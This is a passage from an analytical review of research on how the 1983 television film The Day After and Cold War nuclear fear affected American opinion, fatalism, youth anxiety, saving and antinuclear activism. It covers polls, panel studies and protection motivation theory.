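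The exception was a question about whether Reagan or Walter Mondale, the Democrat who became his opponent in the 1984 election, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war. The share of people who declined to pick either man rose from 47 percent before the film to 58 percent afterwards. This was one of at least seven subjects, and testing many questions makes it more likely that one will show a large difference by chance, but an eleven-point gap would still be unlikely.

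In the 1986 version of the study, Adams and colleagues called this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, political scientists' term for the public gathering behind a president during a crisis. That is a strong term for their finding that people were more reluctant to single Reagan out as a danger, which does not mean they approved of him or his weapons. Viewers who had just watched a war start for unclear reasons might have concluded that one could start under any president. Others may have felt that the subject was too grave for party politics. Shultz may also have influenced the answers, since he was on the air right after the film, while interviewers were making their later calls.

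Other polls offer limited support for a rally. Reagan's job approval rose slightly after the broadcast, according to Mel Friedman's review of the polls in Television Quarterly. But American troops had invaded Grenada less than four weeks earlier, which could also explain the rise. Abt Associates surveyed people in Kansas City, which is destroyed in the film. The share who said they would vote for Reagan over Mondale rose from 44 percent before the film to 47 percent afterwards, while support for American nuclear defence policy fell from 52 percent to 49 percent. A rally should have raised both figures, so these three-point changes in opposite directions look more like sampling error.

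Friedman says that Abt's poll for *Time* found no significant change in attitudes to the threat of nuclear war, while Overpeck says that a poll in *Time* showed more support for Reagan's nuclear policies after the film and less expectation of war. They may be describing the same poll, with Overpeck reporting small shifts that Friedman dismissed. Both also cite a poll for George Washington University, where Adams worked, and this appears to be his team's survey under another name. Counting all of these as separate confirmations would make the evidence from the night seem stronger than it is.

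Warner Amex's Qube, a cable service whose subscribers could answer questions from home, recorded a jump in anxiety about an approaching world war. This was the clearest sign of alarm but also the least reliable, because Qube's subscribers were not a representative sample of the country. The more careful national polls did not find the same jump.

ABC commissioned its own survey but did not ask viewers whether the film had changed their minds about nuclear war. About a third of viewers thought better of ABC, and only 4 percent thought worse of the advertisers. Six percent said that the film's perceived political content had coloured their feelings about it. Most viewers evidently had not watched it as an argument for the nuclear freeze, although conservatives had called it propaganda.

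### What changed over the following weeks

Surveys taken on the night of the broadcast could measure only immediate reactions. Other researchers questioned people days or weeks later and did find changes, mainly in how much people thought about nuclear war and how they pictured it.

Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman published a panel study, *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television*, in the *Journal of Politics* in 1985. By Fiske's account, people thought more about nuclear war after the film, and the effect was strongest among less educated viewers, some of whom also became more worried. But people also thought more about the subject if they had read newspaper articles about the film or discussed it with others. Oskamp's team concluded that the excitement in the media, not the film itself, had made people think about nuclear war. Schofield and Pavelchak found that both viewers and non-viewers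 thought more about nuclear war.

It makes sense that coverage and conversation would matter more than viewing. The film lasted a little over two hours, while the articles and arguments went on for weeks and reached people who had decided not to watch. People who argue about nuclear war with a neighbour also have to put their opinions into words, which may help them remember the subject better than watching does. Another explanation is that people who already cared about nuclear war were more likely to read the articles and start the conversations. A panel study can reduce this problem by accounting for each person's initial views, but it cannot remove it, because interest can also grow between the two interviews for other reasons.

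People's expectations of nuclear war became bleaker. Feldman and Sigelman asked about the aftermath in detail, as did Oskamp's team. Between them, they found more pessimism about shelters, medical care, food, social order, the number of survivors, people's own chances and the prospect of rebuilding the country, all subjects that the second half of the film had illustrated. Young and politically inexperienced viewers were especially likely to tell Oskamp's team that they had learned a lot.

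Adams and colleagues, by contrast, found no change in how severe people thought a nuclear war would be. The results probably differed because the studies asked different questions. Most Americans already thought a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, so a general question about its severity left them little room to become more pessimistic. They could still have vaguely assumed that hospitals would function, until a film showed otherwise. Timing may also have mattered, since the people Adams's interviewers called on the night of the broadcast had not had time to read about the film or discuss it.

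The film's emotional effects are harder to summarise. In a study by Joseph Reser, who worked at a university in Queensland, Australia, viewers described the film as disturbing, frightening, depressing and numbing. Oskamp's team still detected an emotional effect a couple of weeks later. Schofield and Pavelchak found that viewers and non-viewers both became more hopeless, which suggests that the publicity was responsible. But among the students Nelson and Slem tested, only viewers became more anxious. The two results are compatible if the publicity made people gloomier in general and the film's images also frightened those who watched, though nobody designed a study to test this. Telling people to expect an upsetting film also seems to have contributed to its effect. For their 1984 paper *The Day After*, Cross and Saxe surveyed 435 randomly chosen residents of the Boston area. They suggested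 that people who expected the film to have a great impact were more likely to watch it, which made their expectation self-fulfilling.

None of this lasted long. According to Reser and to Schofield and Pavelchak, nuclear war had begun to fade from people's minds within several weeks. Keeping public attention on the subject would have required another event fairly soon.

Fiske reviewed these studies in 1986 and concluded that the film's main effect was to make nuclear war temporarily more salient. It also made people's images of it bleaker and their emotions somewhat stronger. The studies had repeatedly found no effect on policy preferences. The film had essentially no impact on attitudes to arms control or defence spending, how likely people thought nuclear war was, their trust in the government's handling of war and peace, or their belief that they could influence it.

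Her conclusion is convincing, but it rests on fewer studies than the fourteen references she lists for the finding on policy. Two are news reports, in *Time* and the *New York Times*, and two come from the same pair of researchers. That leaves about eleven research projects, most of which existed at the time only as conference papers or unpublished manuscripts. But they used different questions and different kinds of sample, at intervals from minutes to months after the film. If the film had changed policy opinions by a large amount, it is hard to see how all of them could have missed it.

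The evidence rules out the mass conversion that campaigners hoped for and conservatives feared, but not a modest shift in either direction. Adams's survey could easily have missed a five-point rise or fall in support for the freeze, and a rise of that size would have meant more than eight million additional adult supporters. Most of the local studies had smaller or less representative samples. Bartels's warning about careless survey answers also applies here.

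### Why policy opinions did not move

Fiske's ceiling effect applies to the mutual freeze, which most people already supported, but it cannot explain why opinion also did not move on questions where people were more divided or the majority was on the other side. Few Americans favoured unilateral disarmament, so many could still have been persuaded, but the proportion opposed to it did not change. In Kansas City, support for American nuclear policy started close to 50 percent, with ample room to rise or fall. Belief in one's own political influence was low before the film and stayed low. The ceiling also cannot explain why support for the freeze didn't fall, as it would have done if the film had seriously backfired.

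The publicity also reached non-viewers, so comparing them with viewers could miss a change that occurred in both groups. This probably happened with salience, and perhaps with hopelessness, where Schofield and Pavelchak found changes in both groups. Their surveys still revealed the change, because both groups' answers differed from those given two weeks earlier. Researchers found no comparable shift in either group's opinions on policy. Publicity could have hidden a real change in those opinions only if the change was complete before the first interviews. That is possible for Adams, who began interviewing on the night of the broadcast, after weeks of argument, but less likely for researchers who started a week or two earlier.

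More evidence supports Nelson and Slem's explanation, that the film did not address most of the beliefs behind people's policy opinions. In Abt's national poll for *Time*, for example, nearly six in ten viewers approved of the Reagan administration's policies for defence against nuclear war, which relied on deterrence, but almost three-quarters disapproved of threatening to use nuclear weapons to defend America's allies. That threat was a central part of deterrence. Many people had evidently not worked out how their feelings about nuclear weapons related to the policies on offer, and a film about burns and radiation sickness did not help them do so. Underwood argues that the networks' nuclear dramas of the period probably confused viewers, because they mixed fact with fiction and did not explain the issues.

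An earlier film had produced a similar pattern. *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945* used Japanese footage of the two cities that the American government had kept classified, and in 1970 only public television would broadcast it. Donald Granberg and Norman Faye studied its effects in a 1972 article. By Fiske's account, viewers became more anxious and less inclined to want to survive a nuclear war, but their policy preferences did not change. The film used real footage, and there had been no national uproar to influence viewers beforehand. The study therefore weakens the case for publicity as the main reason researchers found no change in 1983. It does not show whether a clearer policy message would have changed viewers' preferences, because this film did not offer one either.

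ABC's *Amerika* comes closer to testing that. The miniseries, which aired in February 1987, depicted the United States under Soviet occupation, with foreign troops travelling under a United Nations flag. Its political slant was obvious, and opposite to the one conservatives had seen in *The Day After*. Critics such as the psychiatrist John Mack feared it would stir up hatred.

Adams polled people before and after the series. George Weigel reported some of the results for the Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC, 1987), taking them from a newspaper column by Ben Wattenberg:

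| Answer | Before *Amerika* | After *Amerika* |
|---|---|---|
| The United Nations is doing a good job | 49% | 50% |
| The United States spends too much on its military | 45% | 42% |
| It spends too little | 15% | 15% |
| It spends about the right amount | 39% | 42% |
| Americans take their freedoms for granted | 80% | 78% |

Even the United Nations, which the series portrayed as a cover for an occupying army, lost no support. Wattenberg compared the series to the dog that did not bark in the Sherlock Holmes story. He said that changing people's minds takes new facts that others can verify and that are repeated "over and over again".

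These figures were published third-hand, without the sample size. The later figures cover only people who had watched, while the earlier ones may include people who did not, so the two may not be fully comparable. Even so, they count against the idea that *The Day After* needed only a political message to change opinions. *Amerika* had one, and any effect it had on these opinions was too small to stand out. Viewers knew that the plots were invented, so perhaps neither drama gave them a reason to trust it on disputed questions, such as what the Soviet leaders wanted.

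*The Day After* may also have strengthened views that people already held, an effect that averages are bad at detecting. Viewers heard opposing interpretations of the film within minutes and could choose the one that suited them. *The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour*, a public television news programme, followed two families who had already demonstrated on opposite sides of the nuclear debate. The Bartons, who favoured a freeze, called the film "a slap in the face" to complacent people and expected the public to become active and vocal. Gene Levy, who believed in deterrence, said it had not changed his opinion because he considered it propaganda, the start of a campaign to stop Americans from defending themselves. If both families became more determined, a poll that counted supporters and opponents of the freeze would have shown no change.

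## Whether fear turned into fatalism

Most pollsters who studied *The Day After* asked about government policy. In their before-and-after survey of households, Schofield and Pavelchak also asked people about themselves, including whether they would want to survive a nuclear war and whether their own political actions could help prevent one.

### Less hope but more willingness to act

In the second round of answers, people reacted more passively to the idea of nuclear war than in the first. They thought they were less likely to survive one and had less desire to, and they had less faith that they could help prevent it. Schofield and Pavelchak called these reactions "depressive in nature". Yet people were more likely to say that they intended to take part in activities against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film.

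Of these changes, only the loss of faith in one's own actions points directly to fatalism. The film showed people dying slowly without medical care, so viewers who lowered their estimate of their chances of survival had simply believed it. Those who said they would not want to survive were judging life after a nuclear war, and dreading that life gives a person more reason to prevent the war. Powell quotes a 15-year-old from New Rochelle, New York, who told a reporter that she would rather die than survive a nuclear war and that the film "really woke me up".

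Viewers felt less able to make a difference yet more willing to try, which is odd. Steyaert had predicted that they would become less inclined to act, because the film frightened them without showing them how to remove the threat. In Schofield and Pavelchak's survey, however, viewers said they were more willing to act. Perhaps some people lost heart while others resolved to do something. Or the same people may have felt both, since a person can think a petition will probably fail and still want to sign it. It is also easy to state an intention without acting on it, and most of the viewers who rang antinuclear groups only wanted information.

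The survey also seems to conflict with Fiske's 1986 review. Fiske wrote that the film had essentially no impact on political efficacy or on how likely people thought nuclear war was, but Schofield and Pavelchak reported changes in both. Fiske was working from their unpublished 1984 paper, and their full article appeared three years after her review.

The studies that found no change were also less able to detect one. Adams's survey on the night of the broadcast could easily have missed a five-point fall in political efficacy. The thesis *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* reports no effects from seeing the film, but it compared viewers with non-viewers, so it would have missed any change that both groups shared.

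Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the changes in both groups, so their result is hard to attribute to the film. The cause could be the publicity, as they suggested, or anything else that happened in those weeks. For example, Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast, which could have made anyone feel less able to prevent a war. A fall in political efficacy is plausible, and Fiske's conclusion of "no impact" was probably too strong, but the evidence for the fall comes mainly from this one survey.

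### Worry and despair among high-school seniors

Diamond and Bachman had much more data, from Monitoring the Future, an annual survey of American high-school seniors that began in 1975. Beardslee (1986) reports in *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* that, for the classes of 1976 to 1982, researchers sampled about 130 public and private schools across 48 states and questioned between 16,000 and 19,000 students each spring.

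Diamond and Bachman measured concern mainly by how often students worried about the chance of nuclear war. Their measure of despair drew on two other statements. One was that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be "the fate of all mankind" within the student's lifetime. The other said that the human race had come through tough times before and would do so again. A despairing student agreed with the first and disagreed with the second. Beardslee gives these figures for worry and for the statement about annihilation:

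| Answer | Class of 1976 | Class of 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Boys who never worried about nuclear war | 19.9% | 4.6% |
| Boys who often worried about it | 7.2% | 31.2% |
| Boys who agreed or mostly agreed that annihilation was probable | 23.1% | 35.3% |
| Girls who agreed or mostly agreed | 20.2% | 36.0% |

Worry among girls rose about as steeply. All of this happened before *The Day After* and the nuclear winter campaign, so neither can have caused it.

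Worry and the expectation of annihilation both rose, but *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors* reports a very low correlation between them. Their parallel rise therefore does not show that worried students were becoming fatalists. If the two were completely unrelated among the boys of 1982, about 11 percent would have both worried often and expected annihilation, 20 percent would have worried often without expecting it, and 24 percent would have expected it without worrying often.

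Besides being interested in government, concerned students tended to believe they had political influence and to care about other social issues. They also tended to oppose unilateral disarmament, which made them unlikely recruits for the peace movement. Despairing students had lower self-esteem, more signs of poor mental health and more behavioural problems. They also distrusted political institutions. Powell, citing Diamond and Bachman's article, reports that they were more likely to feel worthless and cut off from their communities.

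Some arithmetic shows how a single score for "nuclear anxiety" can hide these differences. Suppose a researcher adds a concern score and a despair score together, having put both on the same scale, and the two are uncorrelated. The correlation of the total with any third thing, such as political interest, is then

r(total) = (r(concern) + r(despair)) / √2

Suppose political interest has a correlation of +0.2 with concern and −0.2 with despair. Its correlation with the combined score is zero, so a researcher using that score reports that nuclear anxiety has nothing to do with politics. If self-esteem is unrelated to concern and has a correlation of −0.2 with despair, its correlation with the combined score is −0.14, and worrying about nuclear war seems to go with low self-esteem, when only despair does. These correlations are invented, but the signs for political interest match what Diamond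 and Bachman found.

Something similar may explain why researchers disagreed about whether nuclear fear was unhealthy. Fiske cites work by the psychologist Michael Newcomb that linked nuclear anxiety to drug use, low self-esteem, feeling vulnerable and lacking social support. Other researchers found that the most worried teenagers were rather well adjusted. Newcomb's Nuclear Attitudes Questionnaire has separate scales for concern, fear for the future, denial, and support for nuclear weapons and power. For *Nuclear Fears and Concerns among College Students* (1990), Rabow, Hernandez and Newcomb gave it to 288 students in the United States, Britain and Sweden, and the answers grouped in similar ways in all three countries. Women scored higher than men on concern and fear for the future, and lower on denial.

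Few researchers adopted shared measures of this kind. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) mapped 256 articles published since the end of the Cold War and found that research had moved only partly away from scattered, one-off studies.

Among adults, too, fatalists were not necessarily the most frightened. A study by Hamilton and colleagues, which Fiske describes, sorted people by their outlook on nuclear war. "Altruistic fatalists", who thought a war quite possible and impossible to prevent and had decided to work for the good of humanity in the meantime, reported little anxiety. "Disarmists", who wanted to get rid of the weapons, were the most anxious. In another study, survivalists thought nuclear war was likely and could not be prevented, but that they could live through it. They also did not report being worried.

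Diamond and Bachman did not think the students became more fatalistic over the decade. According to *High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984*, young people tended instead to retreat to the view that nuclear war was not an imminent problem. This is hard, but not impossible, to reconcile with the rise in the table. A 17-year-old's "lifetime" lasts another half-century or more, so a student could expect annihilation eventually without seeing it as an immediate concern.

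Diamond and Bachman concluded that campaigners might have more influence if they argued that war could come soon and spent less time on how terrible it would be. *The Day After* and most of Caldicott's speech did the reverse. But by Powell's account of Diamond and Bachman's results, students' scores on the despair scale seemed to follow their estimates of how likely and how destructive a war would be, while their concern did not. Persuading students that war was close might therefore have increased their despair but not their concern, unless campaigners also persuaded them that they could prevent it.

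### An experiment on denial

The argument that frightening images deepen numbness implies that some people will push the danger away when someone makes them picture it. A thesis from the University of Southern California, *Attitudes and reactions to nuclear weapons*, describes an experiment that caught something of the kind. The researcher assigned 216 college students to four groups:

- Students in the first group filled in a questionnaire. Three weeks later they imagined a major nuclear war, wrote about what might happen to them in it, and answered the same questions again.
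- The second group did the same, but imagined an earthquake.
- The third group imagined the nuclear war and then answered the questions for the first time.
- The fourth group only answered the questions, once.

The third and fourth groups made it possible to check whether the first questionnaire had changed people's answers, a problem most studies of *The Day After* could not rule out.

The effect depended on whether students were already committed to a strategy for preventing nuclear war. Compared with imagining the earthquake, imagining the war made committed students think they were more likely to die in a nuclear war, but made uncommitted students think they were less likely to. The thesis interprets this as a sign that people adjust their beliefs to keep fear down. Committed students also reported more anxiety and concern, and less denial.

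The writing task itself may also have contributed to the drop. To write about what happens to you in a nuclear war, you have to stay alive for at least part of the story, and a student who has just imagined crawling out of a cellar may feel more likely to survive. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because committed students had the same instructions and moved in the opposite direction.

The experiment supports Sandman and Valenti better than the surveys do. A poll that combined committed and uncommitted students might have found no change. But the students were not assigned to be committed or uncommitted, so the difference between the groups may reflect something else, such as knowledge of the subject or interest in politics. The experiment also measured beliefs only a few minutes after a classroom exercise, and a lower estimate of danger at that point does not show that anyone became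 less likely to act.

### How long the distress lasted

In *War of the Worlds Revisited*, Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987) measured viewers' moods with standard psychological tests. Of the 37 people they recruited, 19 watched *The Day After* at a Unitarian church, nine in a medical school classroom and nine at home. All completed the tests immediately before and after the film.

The participants' average anxiety score, on a scale from 20 to 80, rose from 41 to 55. On a separate checklist of adjectives, depression rose from 12 to 21 and hostility from 8 to 13. Of the 32 people with complete anxiety scores, 28 became more anxious and four became less anxious. One man dropped out after writing "drained" on his questionnaire.

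Three days later, the 19 people who returned the final set of forms were about as calm as they had been before the film. But the other 18 had dropped out, and nobody knows whether they had forgotten about the study or were too upset to think about it. The sample was also unusual, since about a third had taken part in groups that tried to raise awareness of nuclear war and nearly all had been to college.

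Daniel and colleagues compared their results with those of earlier experiments that had used the same tests. *The Day After* depressed people more than a documentary about a slaughterhouse had. But it raised men's anxiety by only 11 points, compared with 14 for a film about accidents in a woodworking shop. The researchers suggested that viewers may have defended themselves against the thought of such a large catastrophe, or that losing a finger to a saw seemed a more realistic worry.

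These tests measured how people felt at that moment, but a depressed mood is different from fatalism, the belief that nothing can be done. Someone can feel miserable and still join a campaign a few days later, or feel better and still believe that nothing can be done. Schofield and Pavelchak's questions were more closely related to this belief, and Daniel's group did not ask about it.

### Children and teenagers

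For *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film*, Joanne Cantor, Barbara Wilson and Cynthia Hoffner questioned parents of children aged 3 to 18. By the parents' accounts, older children were more upset than younger ones, although few children seem to have been badly upset. The researchers had expected the age difference because small children respond mainly to what they see on the screen, while older ones understand what it means. Teachers and psychiatrists had worried most about young children before the broadcast, and they may have been worried about the wrong age group. Parents who had stopped a child from watching were more likely to have found the film upsetting themselves.

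However, some of the children whose parents noticed nothing may have kept their fears to themselves. In a 1983 survey of 913 students in California by John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor, 51 percent said that they never talked to their parents about nuclear war. Chavez, Hamilton and Keilin (1986) asked children directly. In a preliminary report on 126 pupils in the second to sixth grades, they concluded that fears of nuclear war responded to events and varied with the child's stage of development.

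*Adolescents and nuclear arms issues* reports a survey of 10,720 New Jersey high-school students. Half expected a major nuclear blast somewhere, a quarter expected a nuclear war involving the United States, and a fifth expected to die in a nuclear blast. Students from different economic backgrounds gave similar answers.

But awareness and worry did not generally go with giving up. Beardslee reviewed studies from several countries, and in three of them the more frightened teenagers were the more confident ones:

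- In California, Goldenring and Doctor asked students to rate 20 worries, so that the questionnaire did not single out nuclear war. The most worried students did better on measures of self-esteem and adjustment, talked more with their parents about nuclear war and were more hopeful that people could prevent it. A second sample of 250 students gave the same result.
- In Toronto, a survey of more than a thousand students found that those who felt afraid almost every day thought more about their own futures and were more likely to believe they had some political influence. The students who reported no fear at all expressed the most helplessness.
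- In Finland, where 6,851 young people answered a postal questionnaire about their health and their hopes and fears, those who were confident that they could help prevent war were more anxious about it than those who saw no possibility of change.

In a comparison of Soviet and American children, almost 90 percent of the Soviet children found the prospect of nuclear war disturbing or very disturbing, yet about 75 percent thought it could be prevented, compared with 25 percent of the Americans. The Soviet children were far from typical, since the researchers recruited them at two summer camps, one for outstanding pupils. Nearly all had taken part in official peace education, which presumably taught them to be hopeful. Even so, their answers also show that a child can be very worried about nuclear war and still think it can be prevented.

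None of this shows that fear did young people good. Confident teenagers may find it easier to admit fear, and families who discuss politics may produce children who both know more about nuclear weapons and expect adults to listen to them. The helpless students in Toronto who reported no fear might have been numb, as Lifton would have suspected, or they might have had little interest in politics or the future for reasons unrelated to the bomb. Newcomb's results likewise don't show that fear did harm. Fiske pointed out that nuclear fear might make people vulnerable, but that people who are already vulnerable might also fix on the nuclear threat.

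Researchers would have had to follow the same children for years to tell these possibilities apart. Beardslee called for such studies in 1986. He reported that nobody had yet shown that the nuclear threat caused serious psychiatric harm, but that no large study had tried to. Part of this gap remained after the Cold War, since Kause and colleagues left clinical mental health out of their review and recommended a separate one.

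### Fear of war and saving

Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported feelings and beliefs. Young Americans who had given up on the future should also have stopped preparing for it. *Some Recent Trends in the Aspirations, Concerns, and Behaviors*, which also used the Monitoring the Future surveys, found that most seniors in the classes of 1975 to 1984 still planned and hoped for marriage, children and a comfortable life. The later classes put more weight on job security and income, which students who expected to die before thirty would have had little reason to do.

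What people do with their money is a better test than the plans they state. Someone who expects a nuclear war has less reason to save, because they and their bank may not survive it. The economist Joel Slemrod and the political scientist Bruce Russett tested this in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, using telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving and more likely to be drawing down their savings. Fear of war was also associated with less favourable changes in saving and with plans to save less relative to current saving.

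A rough calculation suggests how much the fear of nuclear war should reduce saving. People in Fiske's Pittsburgh sample put the chance of a nuclear war within their lifetimes at one in three, or about 1 percent a year if spread evenly over 40 years. A saver who expects to lose everything in a war should therefore treat the risk much like a cut of one percentage point in the interest rate, which would justify saving somewhat less but not spending all their savings.

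People who expect a nuclear war may differ from others in ways that also affect saving. They may be poorer, more impatient or more pessimistic in general, including about their retirement. Russett and Slemrod adjusted for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics, and the link between fear of war and saving remained. The adjustment helps, but it covers only traits that the survey measured, and a few telephone questions are a crude measure of general pessimism. Causation could also run the other way if money troubles make people more pessimistic about the future, including the chance of war.

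By 1990 the Berlin Wall had fallen and fear of nuclear war had declined, so the people who were still afraid were probably less typical than those who had been afraid in 1983. A panel study that recorded the same people's savings before and after their expectations changed would be more convincing than a comparison of different people at one time.

Even if fear of war did reduce saving, the people who saved less may have only thought war was likely, without being fully fatalistic. An activist who believed war was coming unless people stopped it might also have saved little, because they had given their money to the freeze campaign.

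## Whether belief in one's own influence decided who acted

Few of the Americans who feared a nuclear war did anything to prevent one. Even the march in New York in June 1982, the largest disarmament demonstration of its time, drew only about a third of one percent of the population (Darland, 1985, *Attitudes Toward Nuclear Disarmament and Antinuclear Activism*). Worry was far more common than that, so worry alone cannot explain who marched. Many psychologists thought people acted when they believed their own actions would do some good. If so, a frightening film would prompt viewers who already believed this to act, but few of the others.

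### Protection motivation theory

Ronald Rogers set out protection motivation theory in 1975, in *A Protection Motivation Theory of Fear Appeals and Attitude Change*. He proposed that a fear appeal works by leading people to make three judgments:

- Severity: how bad the event would be.
- Probability: how likely it is to happen.
- Response efficacy: how much the recommended action would reduce the danger.

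In the 1975 version these judgments multiply:

protection motivation = severity × probability × response efficacy

If any of the three judgments is zero, the person has no motivation to act. The example below illustrates this with invented numbers for someone deciding whether to write to Congress about the arms race. Each judgment runs from 0 to 1.

| Situation | Severity | Probability | Response efficacy | Motivation |
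|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| After a frightening film | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| No film, but a convincing case that letters work | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.135 |
| The film and the convincing case | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.300 |

The film more than doubles this person's motivation, but her motivation remains close to zero. It could not rise above 0.02 even if she became certain that war was coming. If she believes letters work, the same film adds more than twenty times as much motivation.

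On this account, *The Day After* was unlikely to produce much action because it gave viewers no reason to think that anything they did would help. The theory can therefore explain most viewers' inaction even if they were not numb.

In *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War*, Fuld and Nevin (1988) suggested that the three judgments also affect one another. If responding to a warning won't change the outcome, a person gains nothing by working out whether the warning is true. People who feel powerless may therefore be worse at telling real threats from false ones. Fuld and Nevin concluded that education about the nuclear threat would probably fail unless it also gave people a sense of personal efficacy.

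Rogers revised the theory in 1983, partly on the basis of an experiment on 153 undergraduate smokers reported in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy* (Maddux and Rogers, 1983). The smokers read bogus educational essays that differed in how they portrayed the seriousness and probability of smoking-related illness, the benefits of quitting and the reader's ability to quit. Smokers were more inclined to quit if their essay made illness seem likely or quitting seem effective. Confidence in their ability to quit also directly influenced this inclination, so Maddux and Rogers added self-efficacy to the theory as a fourth component.

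In the revised version, people weigh the severity and probability of a threat against the rewards of carrying on as they are. They also weigh how well a response would work (response efficacy) and their ability to carry it out (self-efficacy) against its drawbacks. The factors within each judgment add together rather than multiply, but the two judgments interact. When people think they cannot cope, a bigger threat either has no effect on their intention to respond or weakens it.

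The distinction between the two kinds of efficacy matters for political action because most people can easily sign a petition or go to a meeting. Someone may be sure that she could spend every Tuesday evening with a freeze group, but stay home because she expects it to achieve nothing and would miss her children's bedtime.

### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

The communication researcher Kim Witte wanted to explain what frightened people do when they see no way to protect themselves. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes two judgments that people make in sequence. They first judge whether the threat is serious and likely to affect them. If they decide it isn't, they ignore the message, as most American householders ignored warnings about radon gas even though the test was cheap and simple.

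If a threat seems serious, people ask whether they can do anything about it. Those who think they can will try to control the danger, for example by wearing sunscreen to prevent skin cancer. Those who think they can't will try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or resenting the people who warned them. In both cases, the larger the threat, the stronger the reaction.

In Witte's model, people reach a critical point when the threat begins to outweigh their sense of efficacy. People with moderate confidence become more willing to act as the threat grows, until it suddenly seems insurmountable and they give up. People with very little confidence reach this point at once. Rogers's first version multiplies threat by efficacy, so it predicts that a more frightening message will make no difference to people with zero efficacy, while Witte's model predicts that it will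 make them more defensive.

Witte put fallout from nuclear weapons, radioactive waste and reactor accidents among the hazards that combine high threat with low efficacy. She based this on the psychologist Paul Slovic's map of hazards, which arranges them by how dreaded and how poorly understood they seem. She admitted that his two dimensions did not perfectly match threat and efficacy. A person can understand very little about fallout and still think that voters could stop the arms race, so her placement of fallout is a hypothesis about antinuclear action rather than a measurement.

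The model is also harder to apply to politics than to health. Someone who fears sun damage can buy sunscreen, but a citizen who fears her own government's missiles has few options besides politics. Witte gives angry protests by people who live beside a nuclear reactor as an example of fear control, but a peace campaigner would count the same protests as an attempt to control the danger. Unless researchers decide in advance which kind of response a march is, the model can explain either high or low turnout.

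### Experiments with messages and a petition

Wolf, Gregory and Stephan applied protection motivation theory to nuclear war in a 1986 article. According to Fiske, people intended more strongly to take part in antinuclear activities if they thought a nuclear war would be both terrible and likely, or if they felt politically capable and believed that political action works. Each link depended on the combination of the two beliefs, as the theory implies. Fiske describes the correlation between political efficacy and these intentions as substantial by the standards of social science.

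This is good evidence that the theory describes what people say they intend to do. But people who like to think of themselves as good citizens may claim both that they can influence the government and that they plan to try.

In a 1989 experiment with 111 students, Janet Schofield and a colleague varied how salient nuclear war was and how much personal risk the students perceived, then gave them a real petition for disarmament by both superpowers. Schatz (1991) reports in a review of this research, *Perceptions of efficacy and socio-political activism*, that students who believed they could help reduce the nuclear threat were more likely to sign, but that a general belief in their influence over government made no significant difference.

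Signing a petition is an action, though an easy one, and the students reported their beliefs before they had the chance to sign. But the researchers measured those beliefs and did not change them. Students who thought they could reduce the nuclear threat may have differed from the others in many ways, including how many petitions they had signed before.

In an experiment, McClenney and Neiss (1989) gave people a message meant to arouse fear, a message meant to increase their sense of efficacy, or plain information, and then looked at who took action on nuclear arms control. Men who received the fear message were less likely to act than men who received either of the others. Women who received it were more likely to act. They attributed the difference to the way men learn to respond to fear, which they called the "macho" response.

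An average across both sexes could have hidden both reactions. Neither Rogers nor Witte gives a reason to expect men and women to react in opposite ways, unless the men felt less able to influence events. The result also fits poorly with Sandman and Valenti's warning that more fear harms people who are already frightened. Women generally reported more concern about nuclear war than men did, so they should have shut down instead of the men. Denial may be a better explanation, because people in the experiment who showed less of it were more likely to act, and women scored lower on it in other surveys. Still, a sex difference in one experiment could be due to chance, and the "macho" explanation needs its own test.

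Among men, the efficacy message did better than the fear message, but so did plain information. The published summaries of the experiment, in the article and in the thesis *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, do not report that the efficacy message produced more action than information alone. The advice to "empower" people depends most on that comparison.

Steyaert's prediction that *The Day After* would make viewers less willing to act follows directly from the theory, but the 63 students who answered questionnaires before and after the film showed no such drop. With so few students, the study could easily have missed a small drop. Viewers in Schofield and Pavelchak's survey, though, were more willing to act after the film than before. On average, fear without instructions does not seem to have reduced motivation as Witte's model predicts.

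### Activists and survivalists

Other researchers started from people who were already active and asked what they believed. In a 1983 study, Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared antinuclear activists with survivalists, who built shelters, stored food and planned how to evacuate their families. Fiske's summary of their results, together with her description of the average American, gives this pattern:

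| Group | Can citizens help prevent nuclear war? | Can they survive one? | Typical action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antinuclear activists | Yes | No | Letters, donations, petitions |
| Survivalists | No | Yes | Shelters, supplies, evacuation plans |
| Average citizen | No | No | None |

Tyler and McGraw found that activists and survivalists both rated nuclear war as relatively probable, but activists tried to prevent it while survivalists prepared to live through it. Each group worked on the part of the problem it thought it could affect, and people who thought they could affect neither part did nothing. This is the clearest support for response efficacy in the nuclear research, and it also shows why fear alone predicts behaviour poorly.

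Survivalists prepared for nuclear war even though they did not believe they had much control over their lives. They held historical forces responsible for nuclear war, not governments or citizens, and their confidence apparently extended only to their own shelters and supplies. Activists tended to feel in control of their lives, but they also thought citizens had a responsibility to prevent war, which could be a reason to act even for someone who doubts that acting will help.

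Darland compared 34 activists in East Lansing, Michigan, with 59 people who were not active. The activists came mainly from three peace groups, and most of the others were students on a psychology course about social movements. The activists scored higher on all twelve of her main scales, including efficacy. These are the correlations of some of the scales with a measure of how much antinuclear activity each person had done or was willing to do:

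| Scale | Correlation with activism |
|---|---|
| Disagreement with current nuclear policy | 0.74 |
| Concern about nuclear war | 0.73 |
| Perceived likelihood of nuclear war | 0.66 |
| Perceived severity of nuclear war | 0.57 |
| Efficacy | 0.50 |
| Belief that protest strategies work | 0.50 |

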